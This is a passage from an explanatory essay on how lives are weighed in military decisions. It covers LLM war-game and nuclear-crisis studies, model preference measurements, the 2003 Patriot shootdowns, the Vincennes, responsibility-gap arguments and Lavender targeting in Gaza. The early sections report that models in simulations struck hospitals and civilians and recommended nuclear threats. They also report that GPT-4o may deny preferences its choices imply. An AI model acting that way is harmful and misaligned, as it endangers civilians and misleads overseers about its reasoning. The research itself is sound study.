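The strikes were also concentrated in a minority of the GPT-4o and Gemini runs. Gemini 2.5 attacked civilian targets in only five of its 30 simulations, but made about 27 such strikes in those five. Llama 3.1 made about 104 in 20 simulations. Both models averaged roughly five strikes in each simulation that had any, so they seem to differ mainly in how often a simulation included such strikes at all. One attack may have provoked others, since the same model played every side.

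The differences between the models are less certain than they appear in the table. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Drinkall found a significant difference in the number of civilian strikes only between Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. He found no significant difference in dual-use strikes, and the region made little difference overall. The rise in average harm during the simulations was significant for all three models.

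The casualty figures don't measure proportionality either. Drinkall gave no figure to strikes on military targets, where the proportionality rule usually applies, so a strike like Kunduz, where bystanders surrounded something the attacker regarded as military, would have added nothing to the score. A few extreme choices can also shift the averages considerably. Seventeen dual-use strikes spread evenly over the five types would average 14 casualties, and a single attack on a hospital would raise that average to about 25.

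Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that he had no human players for comparison. The study therefore can't show whether officers given the same list would have bombed fewer hospitals than the models did.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

Newer versions have replaced all three models that Drinkall tested and the proprietary models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. The 2026 war games used some of these newer versions, but the games were about nuclear escalation and did not repeat Drinkall's count of civilian targets.

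In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing states in a nuclear crisis. The taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced their violence, but they never gave way or withdrew.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions instead of having them play a continuing game. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has built planning software for the Pentagon. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended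 threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

The researchers put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model and most often chose not to escalate at all, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

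The models also gave different advice to different countries in otherwise identical scenarios. They chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may reflect countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias; some of the models' explanations mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

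### How much the answers depend on the question

If a small change in a question alters a model's answer, the answer may not reveal any stable weighting of the options. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that, in surveys of cultural values, superficial changes such as listing the options in descending rather than ascending order often shifted a model's answers by more than human cultures differ from one another.

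Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this problem. They translated their questions into seven languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions within long software logs. The models' rankings hardly changed. When a model kept answering "A" regardless of which outcome was labelled "A", they interpreted this as indifference between the outcomes.

The two findings can both be true. A ranking of 500 outcomes contains many easy comparisons, and almost any wording will rank an asteroid strike below a free kayak. The overall ranking can therefore stay stable while closer comparisons, including those between lives, change considerably with the wording.

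In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they repeated the method with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but embedded the choices in different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates, including those between lives in different regions, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. In a separate test that ranked countries on qualities such as culture and democracy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five to the task, so more capable models are not necessarily more consistent.

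A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about 25 to one or four to one. All three rates favour the same group, so the typical shift would not erase a bias as large as the one reported for GPT-4o, but it could easily reverse a smaller one. In the planner's sum from the first section, the strike was worth 7 − 4*w*, which is 3 units with a weight of 1 and about minus 2.9 with a weight of 2.47. Asking for a different kind of document would therefore change the advice from bombing to holding fire.

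The question is also ambiguous. Asking which "state of the world" a model prefers is a bit like asking it to choose between two pieces of news. News that a lifeboat rescued ten people also implies that a ship sank, so a preference between two such reports may not show whose lives the model values more. This is less of a problem for terminal illness, which exists in every country, but asking whom to save would have been clearer.

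A model's answers to a questionnaire also don't affect whether anyone lives or dies. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether preferences expressed in such answers carry over into behaviour. The researchers fitted the same kind of values to outcomes such as saving 1,000 people from a named country, then made these outcomes depend on success in other tasks. They report a gap between the fitted values and what the models did. War games with human players have a similar weakness. Drinkall cites a suggestion that abstract, computer-assisted games make players more likely to escalate because they hide the harm to people.

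Any armed force that uses a language model will add its own instructions and documents, and perhaps train the model further. In their study, Jensen and colleagues added two sentences, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and one raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points but had no significant effect on most of the other models. The published results are therefore a reason to test a military system before using it, but they are a poor guide to how that system would behave.

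### Coherent choices and weights that nobody chose

If the measurements of GPT-4o are roughly right, its choices are close to rational in the formal sense. Hume's point about the scratched finger applies to them too, since a model can have no circular preferences and still value one Japanese life as much as ten American ones.

That rate could have arisen without anyone at OpenAI choosing it. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that it comes largely from the training text, because models from different companies become more alike as they get larger. Few people would defend it. It ranks Japan, another rich country, far above the United States, which a correction for global poverty can't explain, though someone might use that argument to justify favouring Nigerians over Americans. Asking GPT-4o for its reasons may not help, since it may answer that it doesn't prefer one country's people even when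 its choices imply that it does.

The method may also make models look more rational than they are. Because the model has to answer "A" or "B", it can't say that two options are incommensurable, and researchers treat an even split between the answers as indifference. The colonel with the ammunition depot would produce the same even split, although she doesn't regard her options as equally good. Making one option slightly better, as with the truckload of shells, would help researchers distinguish indifference from a judgement like hers.

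Averaging a language model's answers can hide contradictions that matter in practice. Ten answers to the same question may fit a coherent utility function even if three of them contradict the other seven, and an officer who asks only once could get one of those three.

Defenders of these systems can reply that nobody chose the weights a colonel uses either. She absorbed them from her family, her training and the wars she has seen. Experts also disagree about such weights. An army can put thousands of paired questions to a model, ten times each and in both orders, before the model advises anyone. A colonel given the same test would grow bored or work out what it was for. Drinkall draws a similar lesson when he argues that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

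Developers can also change the choices a model makes. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the choices of a citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions left out of its training.

The reply is partly persuasive. People also apply weights that nobody chose, and a bias that testers can find is better than one they can't. But a test covers only the situations that the testers thought of, and Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that a rate measured in one task may not hold in another. If the testers missed a bias, every headquarters that relied on the same model would repeat it, as with any fixed rule.

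Correcting how a model weighs lives requires someone to decide what the right weights are. In the retraining experiment, a larger Llama model simulated the citizens' assembly, playing six citizens per question with profiles drawn from US census data. An army using this method to correct the weight a model gives Afghan civilians would first have to decide whether to include any Afghans in the assembly.

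## Patriot missiles in 2003 and who answers for a machine's error

Air-defence crews have relied on automatic systems in real conflicts since the 1980s. In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The crews believed they were shooting at Iraqi missiles and did not knowingly accept anyone's death for a military gain, so the question of who should answer for the deaths is not complicated by disputes over how many lives such a gain is worth.

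### A Tornado on its way home

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire at those classed as threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where the software is much more likely to mistake one object for another. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for decades, calls its software "brittle", meaning it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations.

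The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen instantly.

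The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. A descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Army had trained the crew to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

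### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They kept batteries in automatic mode but ordered their launchers onto standby, so no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready again.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile and the command centre accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery reported it too, and each report made the other seem more credible. Hawley writes that the tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile killed White. The director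 had either forgotten or never known what his order would do.

The accounts differ on what the operators mistook for a missile. The Post, citing a US Central Command summary, reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles and that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley attributes the track on the screens to radar interference. In his account, the Patriot missile found no ballistic missile to hit, and its own seeker picked up the F/A-18. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars placed close together can produce such "ghost tracks" when they follow the same aircraft.

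If that is what happened, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery misreads one aircraft in 100. If their errors are independent, both will misread only one aircraft in 10,000. But if interference between their radars causes both errors, the second battery's agreement adds almost no evidence.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. The panel also identified three shortfalls behind the accidents. Identification friend or foe (IFF) performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems did not share enough information. Patriot also operated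 largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq, where coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days.

That ratio affects how far a crew should trust an alarm. Suppose the software detects every missile but wrongly flags one friendly flight in 1,000. Both this error rate and the heavy attack in the second row are invented.

| Situation | Enemy missiles | Friendly flights | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
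|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 41 | 18% |
| Heavy missile attack | 400 | 1,000 | 1 | more than 99% |

The same software, with the same error rate, deserves a crew's trust in the second situation and not in the first. But even an unreliable alarm can justify a shot. If a real missile would kill ten people and a mistaken shot would kill two, and *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, then

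expected deaths if the crew holds fire = 10*p*

expected deaths if it fires = 2 × (1 − *p*)

Firing leads to fewer expected deaths whenever *p* is above one in six, so a crew that knew only the 18 per cent figure should fire, although it would usually be wrong about the target. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could also have waited, but their training discouraged them from considering it. The British inquiry's finding on reclassification suggests that even a short delay might have saved the airmen.

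### No one punished

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile after its launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that investigators had decided against disciplinary action. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he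 did not hold "these young men" responsible.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

In 1988 a US Navy crew made a much deadlier mistake, even though their system's data were correct. On 3 July the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar, but the crew had to identify them.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. An operator picked up an IFF signal associated with Iran's F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from a different aircraft, because he had to adjust the instrument by hand to keep it on a moving target. The airliner did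 not answer the ship's warnings. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, and in the last half-minute an officer reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, although it was climbing. The investigators confirmed that the ship's data had been accurate but could not explain why several people believed the aircraft was descending.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude report was decisive, because a climbing aircraft at that distance could still have attacked. He found no culpable conduct aboard the ship and placed the main responsibility on Iran. On Crowe's advice, the defence secretary had one officer's administrative censure withdrawn.

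The ship's computers had the right altitude, and the crew misread it. *Machine Failing* shows that the display gave an aircraft's altitude without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had fought for such an indicator in the 1970s and lost. Crowe himself recommended that the Navy consider adding one. At least part of the crew's error therefore resulted from a design decision RCA made more than a decade earlier.

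### Matthias and Sparrow on the responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would not fit the usual way of assigning responsibility. People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could have predicted and controlled it. A manufacturer answers for a defect, and an operator for using the machine against its instructions. Matthias argued that if a machine keeps changing its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. He concluded that society must then either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which no one can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

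Patriot's software did not learn from experience. People wrote its criteria and could have checked whether a descending Tornado would meet them. Matthias's argument therefore doesn't excuse anyone in 2003, although it might if the battery had used a classifier that kept learning in the field.

Robert Sparrow turned the gap into an argument against autonomous weapons in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. It runs roughly as follows:

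1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war unless someone can justly be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmer is not responsible for what the weapon chooses to do, especially if he warned its buyers that it might attack the wrong target.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because his orders do not determine which target it chooses.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
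5. No one else is left, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for adults to control fully and too immature to take the blame. He accepts that a negligent programmer is responsible for the results. His argument is about weapons whose choices go beyond anything their makers or users decided.

The second step fits Patriot only partly. Its engineers chose criteria so broad that a friendly aircraft could meet them. They could reply that they had to prepare for every anti-radiation missile in the world and that the Army should have asked for narrower criteria before a war with Iraq. Some people had given the kind of warning Sparrow has in mind. The Army issued guidance against using automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot, and Hawley argued for caution again in 1992, without success.

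Patriot was also not outside its commanders' control in the way the third step requires. Senior officers set the rules for firing in self-defence, decided how to train the crews and sent a battery into the field without all its communications equipment. After the Tornado was shot down, they also knew that the system could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. The tactical director's case is less clear, because his order caused the launch but he may not have known that it would.

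The fourth step is true of Patriot, since nobody can punish it. But three people died with nobody clearly to blame, even though the machine had no will of its own. Engineers, planners, trainers and maintenance crews each contributed something, and few of them could have foreseen how their contributions would combine. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, a term Dennis Thompson introduced in 1980. It calls for a thorough investigation of everyone's part, whereas Sparrow's gap would remain even after one.

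### Three replies to Sparrow

Johannes Himmelreich disputed the third step in 2019, arguing that a commander can be responsible for a weapon's actions without controlling each one. Roughly, she is responsible if the deaths depended on her decision to use the weapon and she could foresee the risk. By this standard, the officers who kept Patriot in automatic mode after 23 March are more responsible for White's death than for the Tornado crew's.

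The reply works best for reckless commanders. If an officer takes a small and sensible risk and someone dies, she should explain her decision, but it may be unfair to blame her. Luck is also a problem, because two officers may accept the same one-in-a-thousand risk and only one may cause a death. If they deserve equal blame, it must be for taking the risk, and Sparrow could still say that nobody is to blame for the death itself.

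Simpson and Müller reject the demand that every wrongful death have a culprit. If engineers reasonably design a bridge to survive all but the rarest floods, nobody has done wrong when an exceptional flood destroys it and people die. Likewise, someone is to blame if an autonomous weapon fails more often than is tolerable, but if its failure rate is tolerable, there may be nobody to blame for the deaths it causes.

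Patriot is hard to judge by this test, because holding fire can kill people too. In the 1991 Gulf War, a software timing error left a Patriot system unable to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. In 2003 Patriot killed three allied airmen and helped protect many thousands of troops. Even if that record is tolerable, Simpson and Müller's defence doesn't cover risks that people could easily have avoided, and the British inquiry found several. According to *Machine Failing*, engineers knew about the timing error before Dhahran and had written a correction, but nobody had made it a priority.

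A critic can also accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they settle whether to use the weapon. Soldiers make honest mistakes too, and armies keep using infantry even though no one is to blame for some of the deaths they cause. Sparrow could answer that a soldier can at least take responsibility in principle, and that we owe this to the people he might kill. This answer has some force as a matter of respect, but saving enough lives could outweigh it, as Purves and his co-authors accept for their own objection.

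### Blame for the nearest operator

Madeleine Elish, an American anthropologist, worries about the opposite outcome, in which people do blame someone, but the wrong person. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the human operator takes the blame for a failure he had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

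The *Vincennes* investigation partly fits this pattern. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the official report and none to RCA. When the findings leaked, Time covered them under the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The reprimand that the Army board recommended after White's death is another example, because it singled out a man whose order the system had turned into a launch.

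But the Navy disciplined nobody over Iran Air 655, and Central Command planned no punishment for the Patriot crews. In these cases military loyalty seems to have protected the operators about as well as the manufacturers. The narrow focus did harm in another way, because an investigation that stops at the operator recommends retraining him and may leave the display or the classification rules unchanged.

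Elish's worry about who actually gets blamed is compatible with Sparrow's argument about who deserves to be. When nobody clearly deserves blame, the bereaved and the public may still want someone punished, and the person at the console is the easiest to find.

### Accountability when there is a minute or less

Commanders have more time to set limits on a weapon before they switch it on than during an attack. For Patriot, narrower criteria based on Iraq's known weapons might have saved the Tornado. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Whoever sets such limits can be asked to justify them later, however fast the weapon fires.

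Limits can still fail when something unexpected happens, such as an IFF fault that the pilots can't detect. They can also create new errors, as the standby rule did for the F/A-18. After that accident the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get that permission, so the new rule protected aircraft partly by leaving troops exposed.

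Under the criminal law doctrine of command responsibility, set out in article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a fairly low mental element, and an officer who ignores repeated warnings about a weapon might meet it. But the rule also requires that a subordinate commit a crime, which a machine can't do and a crew that makes an honest mistake usually hasn't done.

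Prosecutors could instead charge the commander for his own decision to use the weapon. They would then normally have to prove intent and knowledge under the Court's statute. In the *Galić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness, but not negligence, as enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. War crimes law also barely covers killing one's own allies by mistake. A court martial can punish negligence, but only if the armed forces are willing to prosecute their own officers.

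The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual was at fault. She calls these violations "war torts", after tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for injuries. Other dangerous activities already have similar rules. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if no one was careless.

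If the state had to compensate victims' families, they would no longer have to find a guilty person among hundreds of engineers and officers. The state would also have a financial reason, though perhaps a weak one, to fix known defects. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died on flight 655, without admitting legal liability. That is about 6 per cent of the price of a billion-dollar warship. A rich state might accept such payments as a cost of war, and a state that refused to pay would be hard to sue. Families could also be paid without learning who made the mistake.

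Good records help investigators establish what happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists Crowe's first announcements about flight 655, including that it was diving and outside its air corridor. The investigators, who had the ship's data, found that the plane was climbing and inside the corridor. In the Tornado case, British investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and wreckage, as well as witness statements from both countries.

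However, the ship's data could not show why people on the *Vincennes* believed the aircraft was descending. The armed forces also control who sees the evidence. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its summary on White's death, and the summary did not explain how operators had mistaken his plane for a missile. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried in 2018 to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that diplomats and campaigners had adopted without agreeing on its meaning. They built on a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and set two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that people can trace the system's actions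 to at least one person involved in designing or using it who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

Patriot failed the first condition when the Tornado began its descent, because the most important fact, that the aircraft was friendly, had no effect on how the system classified it. The second condition is more useful for understanding the F/A-18 case. People were at the consoles, and a person gave the order, but he either did not understand or did not remember that it would launch a missile. Specialists like Hawley understood the automatic mode but took no part in the decision. US rules required "positive human control" over such systems, and Hawley complains that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

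The tracing condition rules out putting an untrained person in front of a screen and calling him responsible. The responsible person can be a designer or a senior officer, so the condition doesn't require anyone to judge each shot within a minute. But someone can understand a weapon thoroughly and still have no power to change it or stop its use, which makes it hard to blame him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also don't say exactly how much understanding is enough. For Patriot, longer and better training would have helped to meet the condition, but even the designers of a learned classifier may not know why it mistook a particular aircraft for a missile.

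## Lavender in Gaza and approval in seconds

In Gaza, Israeli officers used software that listed tens of thousands of people as suspected fighters. One officer later said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving it. Unlike the Patriot crews, who mistook two aircraft for missiles, these officers expected bystanders to die, so someone had to decide how many deaths were acceptable.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* puts the Palestinian death toll at 73,000, a figure from Gaza's Hamas-run Health Ministry, which counts fighters and civilians together. Senior Israeli officers estimate that two or three civilians died for every fighter, which would mean around 50,000 civilian deaths.

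### What six officers described

In *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham reported what six Israeli intelligence officers had told him. The investigation appeared that April in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

The officers described Lavender as a program for finding suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their accounts, Lavender scored people from 1 to 100. Engineers had trained it on data about known members, and it searched for people with similar characteristics. Four of the six officers said it listed as many as 37,000 men early in the war, according to Ednews.

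According to Abraham, the officers knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong. Some people on the list had only a loose connection to an armed group, and others had none. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

In the early weeks, officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind a name. One said that in the 20 seconds he spent on each name, he mainly made sure the target was a man. This check would catch few errors, because a program trained on male fighters will mostly make mistakes about men. Suppose 10 names in 100 are wrong and one of the 10 belongs to a woman. Removing her leaves 9 wrong names among 99, so the error rate falls only from 10 per cent to about 9.

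The army usually bombed these men at home, at night, when their families were there too. The officers said it was easier to find them there, and that another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked them and reported when they came home.

The number of civilian deaths the army permitted depended on the target's rank. Two of the officers said that in the early weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). For top-ranking Hamas officials, the army reportedly approved strikes that could kill more than 100 civilians, according to TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*.

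TRT World also repeats a claim by three of the sources that the army used only unguided bombs against junior operatives, to save more expensive munitions. The army reportedly held fire if a junior operative lived in a tall building, because sparing the other floors would have required an expensive precision bomb, but it could use a cheap bomb on a building with only a few floors and kill everyone inside. On this account, the price of a bomb affected how many neighbours died, despite the legal duty to minimise civilian harm.

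### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) immediately denied the central claim. In an April 2024 statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the IDF said it had no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence from different sources.

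In June 2024 the IDF published a longer explanation of Lavender and of Habsora, or "the Gospel", a program that suggests buildings and other objects to attack (IDF, 2024). The IDF said analysts had to investigate each suggestion independently and get an authorised officer's approval. According to The Times of Israel, the IDF also says nobody may treat a person as a target solely because he appears in Lavender.

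In *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary based on interviews with 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel, Abraham and the filmmaker Rachel Szor repeated and extended the claims. The title is a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) explains that "twenty NAZA" meant permission for up to 20 civilian deaths in killing one target.

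Fabian summarises the IDF's ten-page reply to the film in *'Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous'*. The IDF said its directives had "never granted automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, whether 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. It also said authorised intelligence officers identify targets, other specialists plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide whether to carry them out. In its view, the interviewees mostly knew only the early intelligence stages.

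If an officer spent the 20 seconds confirming a name and a commander later spent an hour weighing the strike, the decision as a whole was not rushed. But Abraham's source said the 20 seconds came before he authorised a bombing. Without records of individual strikes, nobody outside the IDF can tell how much further review there usually was.

The two accounts also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Abraham never claimed that Lavender dropped bombs by itself, and the IDF's statement that AI has never independently selected a target would be true even if a person had approved every name after 20 seconds. The denial of "automatic authorization" leaves open whether officers could approve strikes up to a certain number of deaths without asking a superior, which is how US casualty thresholds worked.

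### Later reporting and what nobody has verified

In December 2024 the New York Times published its own investigation, based on interviews with dozens of soldiers and officials. It reported that within hours of the attack on 7 October an order had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier wars the limit had often been zero, sometimes five, and only rarely ten or more. The IDF told the newspaper that its rules had changed after the attack but that its forces had kept to the law. The report supports the claim of a limit of 20, which no longer rests on one reporter's work, although most of the newspaper's sources were also anonymous.

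The Jerusalem Post summarised a Washington Post report that senior IDF officers disagreed about the quality of intelligence gathered by AI and about whether people scrutinised the programs' recommendations enough. Some officers therefore had some of the same doubts as the IDF's critics.

The military also faced pressure from political leaders for more targets. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it had not struck 5,000. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or more than 400 a day.

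In *NAZA*, one interviewee said Lavender had an error rate of 15 per cent and had linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. Another described a strike on a senior officer in which the army expected up to 200 civilian deaths. A third said that 500 deaths had been approved for a single target. The IDF called this claim "completely false", according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026).

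The claim about 500 deaths is the weakest. It comes from one person, and The Times of Israel found that the film gave no date or supporting information for it. The newspaper also noticed that the speaker said there was an approval of "like, 500", which the English subtitles made more definite. No single Israeli strike is known to have killed hundreds of people, although the army could have approved such a strike and never carried it out.

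The error rates are uncertain too. The 10 per cent figure came from an internal assessment that no independent body has audited. An "error" could mean a man with no link to Hamas or a member who did not fight. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use.

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that Lavender and three other Israeli tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It examined military publications describing methods that could link a person to an armed group through shared chat groups, social connections or frequent changes of phone or address. It cautioned that it did not have full access to Lavender's exact inputs. The war has driven most people from their homes, and many civilians change their phone and address as a result. A model trained on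 peacetime behaviour could therefore have become less accurate just as the army began to rely on it.

Records of the IDF's estimates would settle much of the dispute. Emily Tripp, director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Arab News for *Can an Israeli film change the debate* that such estimates show what a military knew about the presence of civilians before a strike, but that militaries rarely publish them. Airwars and Sky News matched 17 strikes in Israeli military videos to places where Airwars had documented civilian harm. Those strikes reportedly killed more than 400 people, an average of about 24 per strike. Because the researchers could only match strikes with known civilian harm, the average is a poor guide to the typical strike, and it doesn't show how many deaths officers had expected.

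### The exchange rates behind the reported limits

Suppose the reported limits were real and officers treated them as permission. Let *J* be the military value of killing a junior operative, *S* the value of killing a senior commander, and *w* the weight of one civilian death. By the same reasoning as for the US thresholds, a limit of 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative implies that *w* is at most *J*/20.

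| Reported limit | Highest possible weight of one civilian death |
|---|---|
| 15 for a junior operative | 6.7% of the value of killing him |
| 20 for a junior operative | 5% of the value of killing him |
| 100 for a senior commander | 1% of the value of killing him |
| 200 for a senior commander (*NAZA*) | 0.5% of the value of killing him |

The percentages in the last two rows are smaller because a senior commander is worth more. If every civilian counts equally and each limit is the point where harm becomes excessive, then *S* = 100*w* and *J* = 20*w*, so a senior commander is worth five junior operatives. With the limit of 200 from the film, he is worth ten. Neither ratio is absurd, so the system was at least consistent across ranks. The value it gave a junior operative relative to civilians is more disputed. The US limit of zero for most Islamic State targets implied a far higher weight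 for a civilian death.

The change that the New York Times reported, raising the limit from 5 to 20, lowers the highest possible weight of a civilian death from 20 per cent of *J* to 5 per cent. To keep the weight of a civilian life constant, the army would have to say that a junior operative had become four times as valuable a target. An Israeli officer might well say that, since thousands of ordinary Hamas members had just taken part in a massacre. But he would be changing a judgement about the target's value without using any new information about the people living beside that target.

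These sums assume that the strike kills a real fighter. With an error rate of 10 per cent, a tenth of the strikes have no military value, and the man they aim at is one more dead civilian:

expected value of the strike = 0.9*J* − (20 + 0.1)*w*

The highest weight then falls from 5 per cent of *J* to about 4.5 per cent, and further if the target may be out. An interviewee in the film described a night when strikes killed the families of several Hamas company commanders, who survived because they were away fighting. If only half of such strikes kill a real fighter, permission for 20 deaths implies a weight of at most about 2.5 per cent.

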